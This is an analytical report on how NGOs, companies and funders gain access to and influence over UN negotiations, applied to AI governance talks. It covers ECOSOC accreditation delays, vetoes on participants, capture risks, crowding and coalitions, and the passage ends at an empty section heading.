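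Environmental groups' access and strong treaties may also have a common cause, since the governments that want a strong treaty may be the ones that give the groups access. *The marginal impact of ENGOs in different types of democratic systems* (Böhmelt, Bernauer and Koubi, 2015) describes a similar problem within countries. Democratic institutions give environmental groups more opportunities, but these institutions also favour better environmental policy by themselves, so the groups may add less than people assume.

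The depth of an agreement would be a poor measure of civil society's success in AI negotiations. Böhmelt and Betzold could reasonably assume that environmental groups wanted stronger commitments, but organisations that work on AI disagree more about what they want. Some may want strict limits on releasing powerful models while others want open models with few limits, so a deeper agreement could be a defeat for some of them.

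### Newer tests

Large comparisons are still uncommon. *Engaging non-governmental organizations in global climate governance* (Li, 2025) reviewed 40 studies published between 2014 and 2024 and found that most used qualitative methods, especially case studies.

Vikberg's *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations* compares 15 decision-making bodies between 1975 and 2017. These bodies adopted more policies when outsiders took part, provided that their numbers were modest and the rules gave them an active role, such as addressing the meeting. There was no such increase where outsiders could only listen. The result suggests that access should include the right to participate actively, although the number of policies does not show whose wishes they reflect.

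The UN's human rights reviews come closer to testing influence. In the Universal Periodic Review, governments examine each other's human rights records and make recommendations. NGOs can submit recommendations too, but the government under review has to answer them only if another state takes them up. McMahon (2013), in *The Universal Periodic Review*, found that states' recommendations reflected those of civil society to a considerable extent, but cautioned that this does not prove that civil society's recommendations led to the states'. Both might have described the same well-known abuses.

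*Unpacking the Relationship between State and NGO Recommendations in the UPR* (Etone and Vasilliades, 2025) found that in the reviews of Kenya and Zambia, how closely state recommendations matched those of NGOs depended partly on how the NGOs lobbied and on whether the country had a well-organised NGO coalition. This suggests that the overlap does not arise only because states and NGOs respond to the same abuses. It also gives some reason to think that alliances among non-profits can be useful at the UN, although a quick reading of the 2011–12 survey might suggest otherwise.

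The clearest picture of this exchange between NGOs and governments comes from talks on marine life in the high seas, where a UN working group met nine times between 2006 and 2015. For *The role of NGOs in negotiating the use of biodiversity*, Blasiak, Durussel and colleagues (2017) interviewed participants. Government delegates said that NGOs had run useful workshops and brought in experts, particularly on marine genetic resources and how to share the benefits from them. Both delegates and NGOs stressed that information flowed through personal relationships. Some government representatives felt that NGOs' use of social media had at times made it harder to talk openly.

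NGOs also supplied institutional memory, which the survey did not measure. Of the 1,523 people who attended at least one meeting, only 45 attended more than half of the meetings, and 80% of those 45 represented NGOs or highly industrialised countries. Developing countries changed their delegates particularly often. An NGO representative who has sat through every session can tell a new delegate why the last compromise failed, and few people in the room could correct the account if it were slanted.

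### How well AI fits the theory

Governments had barely begun to discuss AI at the UN when Tallberg and colleagues collected their data, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. The theory's main condition seems to hold, because AI is technical and changes quickly, and many delegations cannot have a specialist for each of the Dialogue's seven subjects. Their diplomats therefore have good reason to consult outside experts. Tallberg and colleagues note that international organisations value outside expertise in science and technology, but in their data, NGOs that worked in those areas did not report significantly more influence at either the UN or UNEP.

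The value of what an organisation offers also depends on who else can offer it. Companies know most about how they trained their models, what their internal tests found and which incidents they have had. They can trade that knowledge for access, either directly or through an industry association. An independent institute may need a company's cooperation to get the same information. The survey gives weak evidence that organisations with such ties tend to have more influence, but the ties could make it harder for the institute to criticise the company.

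Independent organisations have an advantage where officials have reason to doubt what companies tell them. Böhmelt and Betzold cite an argument that several sources help negotiators detect exaggeration and poor data. An outside test of a safety claim would therefore be valuable to negotiators, as would reports from people harmed by an AI system. If a welfare agency's software wrongly cuts off benefits, local groups will probably hear of it before any UN official. They are much less likely to notice a developer breaking a rule on how to train a model, because training happens inside a data centre.

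The Panel that governments have created will summarise existing research for them every year, so an organisation that mainly offers such summaries may find less demand for its work. An organisation that produces new evidence could instead become a source for the Panel.

Security is the main reason to expect less from the trade. Although the Dialogue and the Panel cannot deal with military uses, governments also have security interests in civilian AI, for example because the same model can help find weaknesses in computer networks. They may be unwilling to explain their real concerns to outsiders, and organisations that do not know those concerns will find it hard to supply useful information. It is unclear from the survey how much this matters. NGOs that worked on security at the UN did not report less influence than others, but each rated its influence in the body it was most involved in,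 and few would have chosen a body that kept them out.

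## Who decides which organisations are let in, and can their place be captured?

Surveys of NGOs that work at the UN leave out groups that were never admitted. Governments decide which groups to admit, mostly through two procedures. A committee of 19 states reviews applications for consultative status with ECOSOC and can keep an applicant waiting for years. In some other UN processes, a single government can exclude an applicant by objecting.

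Capture happens when a state, company or funder steers the participating organisations, or the channel they participate through, towards its own interests. Screening applicants partly guards against this, but the governments that screen them also have their own interests.

### How an application gets stuck

Any member of ECOSOC's Committee on NGOs can ask an applicant a question. The Committee, which meets twice a year, then normally postpones the application to its next session, where any member can ask another question. Members can therefore delay an application repeatedly without having to argue that the applicant fails the criteria or vote to reject it.

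The Committee sets no limit on the number of questions an applicant can be asked, and the questions can look harmless. In May 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Bahrain asked ALQST, a group that documents human rights abuses in Saudi Arabia, for its work plan, its planned sources of funding and an explanation of how its projects related to ECOSOC's mandate. A charitable foundation might ask the same things. CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee* reports that the International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited 15 years because of obstruction by India. The network counted more than 100 questions and said it had answered all of them promptly, according to The Tribune's *UN economic council accredits nine NGOs amid objections*.

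In January 2025, the Committee recommended most new applicants for status (119 of 213), but only 29 of the 323 whose applications it had previously deferred (ISHR, 2025). ISHR's later counts also show a gap between the two groups.

| Session | New applications recommended | Previously deferred applications recommended |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% of 213 | 9% of 323 |
| May–June 2025 | 57% of 258 | 7% of 356 |
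| January–February 2026 | 62% of 237 | 17% of 381 |
| May–June 2026 | 70% of 102 | 5% of 361 |

Over the four sessions, a deferred application had roughly a one in ten chance of getting through each time. If all deferred applicants faced those odds, about half would still be waiting after six or seven sessions, which is more than three years. But the odds vary a great deal between applicants. A group that forgot to attach its accounts can get through at the next session, so a group that a government dislikes will typically wait much longer than the average suggests.

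Applicants cause some of the delay themselves. At the session that ended in June 2026, the Committee deferred 322 applications and closed another 49 because the applicants had not replied in time, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. But the questioning can also lead applicants to stop replying. ISHR's *UN NGO Committee resumed session* (2026) noted that two of those 49 had answered questions for more than eight years before they stopped.

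China, India and Pakistan asked more than half of the questions at that session, but which governments use delay changes with politics. A year earlier, the United States had accounted for nearly half of all deferrals and China for almost a third, according to ISHR's *Crucial questions on civil society engagement still open* (2025). In January 2026 the United States asked no questions.

Governments elected the members for 2027–2030 on 8 April 2026, with 20 candidates for 19 seats. Only the Eastern European group had more candidates than seats, and Belarus lost to Estonia and Ukraine. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, rates civic space as closed or repressed in 13 of the 19 states elected.

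Reformers want the Committee to limit its questions to the criteria in Resolution 1996/31 and to let applicants answer online, since they now have to travel to New York to speak to it. In March 2026, 125 organisations joined a letter asking for faster and more transparent reviews (Vienna NGO Committee on Drugs, *NGOs call for fairer ECOSOC accreditation process*, 2026). But the Committee's members must agree to changes in its methods. ISHR reports that when the Committee considered a reform text, India negotiated the removal of a passage on virtual participation by NGOs that already had status.

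### The vote that overrides the Committee

ECOSOC can admit a group that the Committee has held up if a government brings the case to a vote. In July 2022, the United States proposed adding six blocked human rights groups, including the foundation that runs Wikipedia, to the list of approved applicants. Singh (2022) reported that India and six other states voted against. That December, ECOSOC voted 24 to 17 for a second American draft, which admitted nine more groups, including the Dalit network. ISHR's *ECOSOC votes to grant 7 long-deferred NGOs consultative status* describes a third override of the Committee, in July 2023.

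Abstentions help the applicants in these votes. ECOSOC has 54 members, but its *Draft decision E/2023/L.32* (2023) passed with only 24 votes, because 11 states voted against it and 12 abstained, according to the official record. *Draft decision E/2024/L.23* (2024), another ECOSOC text on NGO applications, passed by 25 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions.

An applicant stuck in the Committee needs one government to sponsor it and about two dozen to vote for it. Few groups find a sponsor. The three overrides of 2022 and 2023 admitted 22 groups, while the Committee has had more than 300 deferred applications at every recent session.

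### Losing status

Governments can also take consultative status away. In the Committee on 26 January 2026, Algeria accused Il Cenacolo, an accredited group in Italy, of making politically motivated statements at the Human Rights Council, and CIRAC, an accredited group in Geneva, of selling passes to UN premises. Four days later the Committee voted 11 to 4 to withdraw Il Cenacolo's status and suspend CIRAC's for a year, according to ISHR's *NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups through gravely concerning process* (2026). CIRAC's reply had arrived in French that morning, and members voted before they had a translation.

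ECOSOC confirmed both decisions in June without a vote. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, Switzerland protested on behalf of 36 states that the groups had received no clear written reasons, and noted that the Committee was using these measures for the first time since 2021. Algeria answered that four days was the standard period, that the Committee had seen detailed evidence, and that a vote ensures no member holds a veto. Selling passes would be a good reason to remove an organisation, but "politically motivated" statements are a much more worrying ground, because a government can describe almost any criticism of its record that way.

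### When one government can say no

Outside ECOSOC, other UN bodies set their own terms. The working group on the security of information technology, in which governments discussed rules for state behaviour in cyberspace from 2021 to 2025, used a "no-objection" procedure, set out in rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office:

1. A group with consultative status told the UN secretariat that it wished to attend.
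2. Any other group submitted information on its purpose, programmes and activities.
3. The secretariat sent the names of this second set of applicants to all governments.
4. If no government objected, the applicant could attend formal meetings, speak in a session set aside for outsiders and submit papers. A single objection kept it out.

Governments accredited 54 of the 86 organisations that applied to the OEWG and refused the other 32. Digital Watch's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns* counts another 17 groups that got in through their consultative status. CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns* lists Microsoft and the World Economic Forum among those refused. Governments also refused the CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit, and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies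 that protested the decision in *Industry Perspective Rejected*.

When governments designed a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism on ICT security, they argued over whether one state should still be able to veto an organisation's participation. The European Union opposed the veto, while Russia and Iran wanted to keep the existing limits, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 6*. Canada and Chile, with the support of 41 states, proposed a majority vote as a last resort, according to interface's *Position Statement*. But the talks required consensus, so the states that favoured the veto could block its removal, and it stayed.

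In 2026 governments made heavier use of their power to block applicants than before. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that they blocked 50 of the 92 applicants, and that Russia alone objected to 43. An objecting state does not have to give a reason. The chair may spend up to three months trying to get the objection withdrawn, but a blocked organisation has no formal appeal. Hakmeh and Kaspar both work for blocked organisations, so they have a stake, although their complaint rests on counts and public rules.

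The blocked groups can still send papers, hold events and join informal thematic groups, which Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* lists for 7–11 December 2026. More than 30 organisations and experts argued in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026) that outside advice matters far less once governments have negotiated a text. Hakmeh and Kaspar add that poorer states lose most, because rich ones can pay for research and consult their own companies.

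Groups with consultative status skip the objection stage in the new mechanism, as they did in the old one. This may be the best reason for an AI organisation to endure ECOSOC's queue. The AI Dialogue has not required consultative status so far, but a state that wants fewer outsiders there could propose the cyber rules as a model at the 2027 review.

### Capture by states

A government that cannot exclude its critics can send a friendly organisation, which diplomats call a GONGO (government-organised non-governmental organisation). The GONGO can praise the government's record and use up speaking time that a critic would otherwise have had.

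The UN's rules do not reliably keep out NGOs that serve a government. Resolution 1996/31 defines an NGO as an organisation not established by a government or intergovernmental agreement. An NGO may have members chosen by a government, provided they do not interfere with the free expression of its views, and it may take government funding if it declares the funding. Because these rules deal with how a group began and what it discloses, a ministry that wants a loyal group can have a retired official found it.

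China is the best-documented case. In its 2025 investigation *China Targets*, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists examined 106 NGOs from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan that had consultative status, and found that 59 had close ties to the Chinese government or the Communist Party.

That number measures ties, which are weak evidence of who decides what a group will say. Chinese law has generally required an association to find an official sponsor before it can register, so even a sincere environmental group may have one. Elsewhere, many respected aid and human rights organisations take grants from governments. A better test is whether a group has ever opposed its own government on something the government cared about.

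A state can also gain from NGOs that it does not control. In the doctoral dissertation *Allies of Convenience*, McWard (2023) gives the United States much of the credit for international organisations opening up to NGOs. McWard uses statistics on many organisations, declassified reports, and a new dataset on NGO participation at the World Bank from 1982 to 2011, drawn from more than 1,000 archival documents.

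McWard argues that when the United States starts to lose control over an international organisation, American officials work with NGOs to change its rules and give outsiders more access. Once inside, the NGOs pursue their own aims, but their presence dilutes the influence of the other actors, which gives powerful member states more chances to intervene. In this "alliance of convenience", as McWard calls it, the NGOs advance their cause and the United States regains some control.

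One case is the World Bank's Inspection Panel, created in 1993 to hear complaints from people harmed by the Bank's projects. A complaint can bring a project back before the Bank's executive directors, among whom the United States has the largest vote. A village that complains about a dam therefore gives the US government an occasion to act, even though the village is not acting on its behalf. Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, told NGOs in 2001 that they were "such a force multiplier for us", and added that cooperating with them did not mean co-opting them.

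If McWard is right, a state can capture the channel while every group in it stays independent. Whether the NGOs should mind is debatable, since they got access they wanted and used it for their own purposes. The finding may not apply well to AI talks. Votes at the World Bank depend on shareholding, whereas each state has one vote in the General Assembly. NGOs at the Bank also often carry out projects instead of lobbying, as Muslim Aid did when it took over much of the work on a stalled drainage scheme in Indonesia after the 2004 tsunami. But the research gives a reason to ask what a government expects to gain when it argues for wider access, as well as when it argues for less.

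### Capture by companies

Companies have an easy way in, because the UN counts their associations as NGOs. They can also send more people than most campaigns can afford. At the talks on a treaty against plastic pollution, the Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL), an advocacy organisation, went through the lists of participants and counted the lobbyists for the fossil fuel and chemical industries:

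| Session | Industry lobbyists |
|---|---|
| Nairobi, November 2023 | 143 |
| Ottawa, April 2024 | 196 |
| Busan, November–December 2024 | 220 |
| Geneva, August 2025 | 234 |

A coalition of independent scientists had about 60 people in Geneva. CIEL counted 234 lobbyists there, 19 of them on national delegations. Those 19 had access to closed meetings, so they probably mattered more than the other 215.

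The Geneva session ended without a treaty, but the lobbyists may not have caused this. Several oil-producing states opposed limits on plastic production, and they had their own economic reasons to do so. CIEL's counts show that access was unequal, but not how much influence the industry had.

The same difficulty affects complaints about a proposed UN treaty on business and human rights, which governments have been negotiating since 2014. In *Shaping the rules*, Oliveira Soares and Paranhos (2026) write as campaigners for the treaty. They object that corporate lobby groups get privileged access to talks about their own legal liability, and point to a draft article on liability that now focuses only on criminal conduct. Lobbying could explain that change, but so could the search for wording that reluctant governments will accept, which the paper also mentions.

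One proposed remedy for capture comes from the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, adopted in 2003. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco control policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under guidelines that the parties adopted in 2008, officials should meet the industry only when necessary to regulate it, and in public where possible. They should not accept laws drafted by the industry, and governments should not include its employees in their delegations to the convention's meetings.

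This closes the route that CIEL found in Geneva, where lobbyists came in on national delegations. It also applies in the ministries where governments form their positions. But governments have to apply it to themselves, and a finance ministry that earns a lot from tobacco taxes may not be strict.

Article 5.3 rests on the premise that the tobacco industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health, since the product kills people when they use it as intended. AI companies are a harder case. Governments want many of their products, and regulators need the companies' test results and incident records. A complete ban on contact would leave negotiators knowing less about the systems they want to govern. Parts of the tobacco rules would still work well, such as publishing records of meetings and keeping company staff off national delegations. (Governments would also have to decide whether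 a non-profit that depends on an AI company's money counts as part of the industry.)

Evidence on AI companies' influence comes mainly from national and European policy. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies could capture regulation in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 named direct advocacy, and 10 named the funding and shaping of academic research. The interviews show which channels experts worry about, but not how often each one changes a law.

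In 2023, *Time* magazine obtained documents on OpenAI's lobbying over the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI had argued that officials should not classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, and the version that the European Parliament approved that June did not classify them that way. The final Act, adopted in 2024, still placed separate duties on general-purpose models, so OpenAI got its way on classification but did not escape regulation. Keeping companies out of the conference hall would not have prevented this lobbying, because OpenAI approached officials directly.

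### Dependence on funders and officials

ECOSOC has sound reasons to prefer organisations funded by their members. A group with two donors risks far more of its income by annoying one of them than a group with 10,000 subscribers does. Donors seldom need to give instructions, because they can fund people who already agree with them. These people may be sincere, but the range of views that reaches negotiators then depends on what a few donors find convincing.

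This criticism has already come up in AI policy. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was helping to fund fellows who worked on AI in US congressional offices. Critics told *Politico* that the fellows drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms, which could benefit the leading AI companies. The organisation that ran the fellowships denied pursuing a particular policy agenda. Both accounts could be true, since a funder can change what a legislature discusses just by paying for more people with one kind of expertise.

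Disclosure is the usual remedy, but hostile governments can misuse it. Bahrain's question to ALQST about planned funding would be fair if a neutral examiner asked it, but an honest answer may endanger a group's supporters in a repressive country.

Closeness to officials creates a different dependence. A group that gets drafts from a friendly diplomat will hesitate to attack that diplomat's government in the press. The Committee on NGOs has similar power over groups that already have status, because it reviews reports on their activities every four years. At the session that ended in June 2026, it took note of 521 of the 714 reports before it. Israel's delegate, whose government had voted against the two penalties in January, said at the closing meeting that organisations should not have to fear disproportionate consequences for holding different views.

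It is hard to tell how much groups moderate their demands, because the demands they decide not to make leave no record. Resignations are more visible. In 2016, several large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, a forum where they could discuss good practice with civil society organisations. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, explaining that it had not seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now had also come to support bans on some uses of facial recognition, which it did not expect the partnership to endorse.

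### Telling an alliance from capture

Ties to companies and officials may also make a group effective. The survey by Tallberg and colleagues provides weak evidence of this for business ties, and the high seas talks provide some for personal relationships with delegates. A group that refuses all such contact keeps its independence, but it may never learn which clause negotiators are about to drop.

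The protest against the cyber vetoes was a useful alliance. Microsoft, Access Now and digital rights groups from Latin America, Africa and Asia all signed the joint statement. The company and the campaigners both said openly that they wanted to be admitted to the talks, and nothing in the statement required the campaigners to be less critical of Microsoft on other matters.

To distinguish alliance from capture, a researcher has to look at issues where the partners' interests diverge. In a hypothetical case, an AI research institute has long called for independent testing of powerful models before release. In March it accepts a grant and early access to models from a developer. In June it publishes a paper proposing that developers test their own models and report the results.

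The change looks suspicious, but the dates alone do not prove that the grant caused it. If similar institutes without such grants made the same change in June, the cause may be something they all faced, such as an important government ruling out independent tests. If only the funded institute changed, the grant is a more likely cause. The grant agreement would also help, especially any clause that lets the developer review or delay publications. The institute's accounts would show how much it depends on the grant, since losing 5% of its income would be much easier to bear than losing 70%.

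Internal papers could show whether the institute changed its mind because of evidence. If its staff used the early access to run tests and found that outsiders could not run them well, the institute should be able to publish the results, and people with no stake in the developer should find them persuasive.

The researcher should also check what the institute got in return for softening its demand. If it gave up independent testing and obtained a binding duty to report results, which the developer had opposed, it made a trade that its supporters can judge. If the developer had offered such reporting all along, the institute got nothing for its concession. The strongest evidence against capture would be a published finding that cost the developer money or embarrassed it while the grant was still running.

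## Does a larger crowd weaken each organisation's voice?

McWard argued that outside organisations dilute the influence of the other actors in an international body. They may also dilute one another's influence. The cyber talks of 2021–2025 admitted 71 organisations, while the first AI Dialogue, in Geneva, admitted more than 1,000. Getting into the Dialogue was much easier, but each organisation had to share the meeting with many more others.

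A larger crowd could leave each organisation with less speaking time and less of the diplomats' attention. Officials may receive more information than they can process, so that a good paper goes unread. The agenda may also include so many causes that governments reach no decision on any of them. These problems need different remedies. A longer meeting would ease the shortage of time, but it would give officials more to read and hear, and it would not make governments choose between causes.

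### How many could speak in Geneva

We can use the Dialogue's programme to calculate an upper limit on the share of organisations that could speak. The calculation is only illustrative and uses round numbers and generous assumptions.

Organisations could sign up to speak in four thematic discussions, each of which lasted three hours according to the programme in the Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Speakers had three minutes before the microphone switched off, according to the transcript of the first discussion, the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*. An hour holds 20 speeches of that length:

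4 discussions × 3 hours × 20 speeches = 240 speeches

Even if no government, panellist or chair had spoken, fewer than a quarter of the organisations could have spoken once each. (The United Nations had originally planned two hours for each discussion, which would have left room for 160 speeches.) The two plenary sessions for all groups added two and a half hours in total, enough time for 50 more speeches, but an ordinary organisation could not sign up for those.

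More realistic assumptions lower the ceiling considerably.

| Assumption about the four discussions | Outside organisations that speak | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| They get every minute | 240 | 24% |
| Governments take every other turn | 120 | 12% |
| As above, and panels and opening remarks take two-thirds of the time | 40 | 4% |
| Every discussion goes like the first one | 20 | 2% |

A shortage of slots only partly explains why so few outside organisations spoke in the first discussion. Although the organisers meant to alternate between governments and outside organisations, 17 governments and 5 outside organisations spoke from the floor. The chairs called eight more outside organisations, including WWF International, but nobody came to the stage. Some of the missing speakers may have been in the other discussion, held at the same time.

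Three minutes is also short enough that speakers get cut off. A research fellow from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, left a proposal for the co-chairs' summary until the end, and the microphone cut out halfway through it. Government delegates from Egypt and Costa Rica also lost their last sentences.

A seat on a panel gave a speaker a better chance of getting attention than three minutes at the lectern. Of the 12 people on the programme for the first discussion's two panels, two came from campaigning organisations. One of them, Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, had time to set out an argument about manipulative design and recommend human rights impact assessments. Later that afternoon, Kenya's technology envoy said he agreed with a point she had made. This is a small sign of attention and falls well short of influence.

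Most lobbying happens outside the formal sessions, where time is short too. If 1,000 organisations had each wanted ten minutes with one of the two co-chairs, each co-chair would have needed more than 80 hours, and the Dialogue lasted two days. Organisations could also hold side events. The United Nations counted 59, with about 100 additional speakers, but they competed with each other for an audience.

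### More papers than officials can read

Written submissions take up no speaking time, but somebody has to read them. At 20 minutes each, the 1,532 submissions to the Dialogue would have taken one person about 511 hours, or nearly 13 working weeks, and the deadline was less than ten weeks before the meeting. A small team could have read them all in time, but comparing and checking their evidence would have taken much longer.

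The UN used a form to make submissions easier to process. The submission from CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and an international coalition on digital rights, shows that the form asked each organisation to choose at most four of the Dialogue's seven subjects as priorities and explain the choice in no more than 300 words. Officials can count such answers quickly, but the form suits an organisation with a preference better than one with a complicated finding, and the survey by Tallberg and colleagues suggests that expertise is a large part of what NGOs can trade at the UN.

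Counting responses also gives organisations a reason to send more. In October 2020, a group of civil society organisations began a campaign for a European law on companies' responsibility for abuses in their supply chains, and built its own website for people to respond to the official consultation. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Is the EU's consultation process broken?*, the website collected 120,000 responses in four months, while a typical consultation gets about 80. That many responses show that many people care, but they are much less useful as evidence about supply chains, because the last 100,000 probably contained little that officials had not already read.

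*In over their heads* (Chalmers, 2014) examined more than 750 European legislative proposals from 2009 to 2013 and found that public consultations tended to lengthen the time it took to pass a law. The delay was smaller where decision-makers and their staff had enough capacity to process the submissions, which suggests that reading them caused part of the delay. A slower law is not necessarily worse for the groups that took part, since officials may be taking longer because they are reading the submissions properly.

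The UN is probably more easily overloaded with papers than the European Union because its secretariats are small and its budgets are tight. But a large number of papers can still help if they add evidence instead of repeating general statements, such as that AI should be trustworthy. Officials can compare the results of several independent tests of the same AI model, so even a fifth test can be very useful.

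### An agenda with room for every cause

The first thematic discussion in Geneva had to cover the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI. In the opening minutes, an official from the UN Environment Programme asked for the environment to be added to next year's list. Speakers then raised children's data, the price of computing power, languages with few speakers, deepfakes, mining and the bombing of a university, among many other topics. Armenia's deputy minister remarked that the question "cooperate on what?" was missing from everyone's calls for cooperation.

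Governments had designed the Dialogue in Geneva not to take decisions, so this range of subjects does not explain the absence of one. Researchers can only test whether crowds make decisions less likely by studying bodies that do adopt them, as Vikberg did.

Earlier researchers had made two opposite predictions. One was that more outside organisations should lead to more policies, because they bring information about what a policy would do and which compromises other states might accept. The other was that more organisations could lead to fewer policies, because they also bring competing interests and new issues that governments need time to deal with. Vikberg added three possibilities that might reconcile these predictions. The number of policies might rise with participation up to a point and then fall, the effect might be stronger for citizens' groups than for business, or it might depend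 on whether outside organisations could take an active part.

The study, an undated conference paper, covers eight global organisations, including the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Whaling Commission. Vikberg used meeting records to count the outside organisations at each body, counting each one once regardless of how many people it sent and excluding those on national delegations. Vikberg sought to explain how many policies, including resolutions, decisions and declarations, the body adopted in a year.

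Simply comparing participation with resolutions would be misleading, because an epidemic might bring both more NGOs and more resolutions to the WHO. Vikberg therefore looked at two bodies in nearly every organisation, usually the full assembly and a smaller executive council. An epidemic affects both bodies, so it is a less likely explanation if participation and resolutions go up in the assembly while neither changes in the council. The models also used participation from the previous meeting year, so that it came before the policies.

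Vikberg found no general tendency for participation by outside groups to raise or lower the number of policies, and no clear difference between citizens' groups and business. However, how many groups took part and what role they had did matter.

| Comparison | Change in policies adopted |
|---|---|
| From 10 to 20 outside organisations | 5% more |
| From 90 to 100 | 4% more |
| Each addition above about 365 | Fewer |
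| 10 more, where outsiders may take an active part | 4% more |
| 10 more, where they may only watch | 2% fewer |

The International Whaling Commission illustrates the last two rows. For most of the period, its main body let outside organisations make statements, and its output increased along with their numbers in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In its Scientific Committee, where most outsiders could only observe, participation fell over the years while output rose.

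The turning point of 365 organisations is not a reliable safe limit for AI meetings. Most of the bodies Vikberg studied had about 20 to 40 outside organisations and rarely more than 100. Only the WTO's Ministerial Conference ever exceeded 365, in four of the years studied. When Vikberg left this conference out, the gains from extra participants still levelled off, but no other body was crowded enough to show what happens beyond the peak. The Ministerial Conference also only lets outsiders watch its plenary sessions. Vikberg tested the size of the crowd and whether outsiders had an active role in separate models, so either might explain the fall.

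The finding on active roles is less secure than the one on modest numbers. It reversed in the strictest version of the analysis when the Ministerial Conference was excluded. Vikberg considers that version unreliable because excluding the conference leaves few bodies in which outsiders can only watch.

Campaigners sometimes want negotiations to end without an agreement, as the WTO's 2003 Ministerial Conference in Cancún did. Campaigners there strengthened the position of developing countries that opposed the trade terms richer countries wanted, and a study Vikberg cites argues that such activism could tip the talks towards failure. A conference like that counts as poor performance in Vikberg's data, but it was a victory for many of the campaigners, and the size of the crowd may have helped them.

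A body may also pass dozens of resolutions that no outside organisation asked for, so Böhmelt and Betzold's link between more environmental groups and deeper commitments is a useful complement. Neither study supports keeping the number of organisations low for its own sake. But neither measures how a single organisation fares when the number of others doubles, so that organisation could lose influence even while the body as a whole does more.

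### Competition for money and attention

Organisations react to a crowd by changing what they do. *Crowded Out*, Bush and Hadden's 2025 book on international NGOs, describes three trends: people are founding fewer of them, the organisations are specialising more, and they are spreading their activities across more of the world. The book attributes these trends to competition in fields that have become crowded, drawing on new data, a large survey and dozens of interviews.

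The project grew partly out of Hadden's earlier research on the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, which attracted a huge influx of civil society groups. The results for their cause were mixed, and the larger numbers made it harder for the groups to communicate and coordinate.

Specialisation could help an organisation in a crowded negotiation. A delegate with a question about incident reporting would rather call the one group that works only on that than search through many general position papers. But each specialist has a reason to press for its own paragraph, and if they all do, the agenda gets longer. There may also be nobody to notice when two of the paragraphs contradict each other.

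Competition can also affect how boldly organisations speak. In earlier research, Bush found that competition among NGOs promoting democracy abroad encouraged a more technical and less confrontational approach. If the same happens in AI governance, a larger number of groups could make a narrower range of demands. This is speculative, though, because funders of AI work differ from the governments and foundations that pay for democracy programmes.

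### Speaking through a coalition

Coalitions are the obvious remedy, and governments use them too. At the meeting that launched the Dialogue in September 2025, single delegations had three minutes to speak and groups of states had five, according to the United Nations' *High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). One state could speak for ten in five minutes, whereas the ten speaking separately would have needed half an hour. In Geneva, Russia urged delegations to sign up to a statement that Zambia had read out for a group of states, and asked the co-chairs to put its text in their summary.

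When outside organisations form a coalition, they need less speaking time, and officials read one paper instead of twenty. Members can also split up to cover discussions that run at the same time. A joint paper can show diplomats that 50 groups from several regions support a proposal, which would be hard to see from 50 separate papers.

The evidence for coalitions is weaker than this reasoning suggests. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *How to be heard as a small fish in a big pond* (2016) draws on the survey by Tallberg and colleagues to recommend that a group protecting mangroves in Madagascar link up with other NGOs, for example in Sri Lanka, to influence the UN Environment Programme. Sharing experience with Sri Lankan NGOs may well be sensible, but the survey found a clear benefit from ties among non-profits only in the regional organisations, not at the UN Environment Programme.

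One reason may be that agreeing on a joint text is difficult. In a hypothetical coalition of ten organisations, each has three demands, one shared by all and two its own. Including every demand would make a list of 21, with less than nine seconds for each in a three-minute speech. Including only what all ten asked for would leave one demand, likely the mildest. The joint report on the Dialogue shows how a list can grow, with proposals ranging from a ban on social scoring to help with visas (CADE, *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*).

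A coalition can avoid both results by ranking its demands. The NGOs that campaigned for the International Criminal Court did this at the 1998 Rome conference, where governments negotiated the court's statute. Their coalition had several hundred members with different priorities. It made a just, effective and independent court its first goal and took no common position on most clauses. It shared information among members and divided up the work of following the talks. Members lobbied for more specific demands under their own names or in smaller groups, such as the Women's Caucus for Gender Justice.

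The coalition's slogan had to be vague to keep its members united. A government that wanted a weak prosecutor could also say that it supported a just and effective court, so the members had to make the harder arguments themselves. Some of them won important provisions they had asked for. The statute lets the prosecutor open an investigation without a request from a state, if judges approve, and it lists rape, sexual slavery and forced pregnancy among the court's crimes. Many members had also wanted the court to have jurisdiction over these crimes wherever they happen, but the statute does not go that far. A large group of governments also favoured a strong court, so the ranking cannot explain all the gains.

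Ranking demands also disadvantages the members whose demands come last. They lend their names and staff time to other members' priorities and may get nothing in return. If they lobby separately for what the coalition left out, governments hear two messages and can choose the more convenient one. Larger organisations can usually spare more people for drafting, so a small group may have to compete for attention inside the coalition much as it did in the conference hall.

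These drawbacks are smallest when the joint demand is narrow and members remain free to disagree on everything else. The organisations that protested against the vetoes in the cyber talks needed to agree only that governments should let them in. Similarly, AI groups that disagree about open models could jointly ask for things such as published drafts or longer speaking slots without agreeing on what they would say.

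## Does inside lobbying work better than outside pressure?

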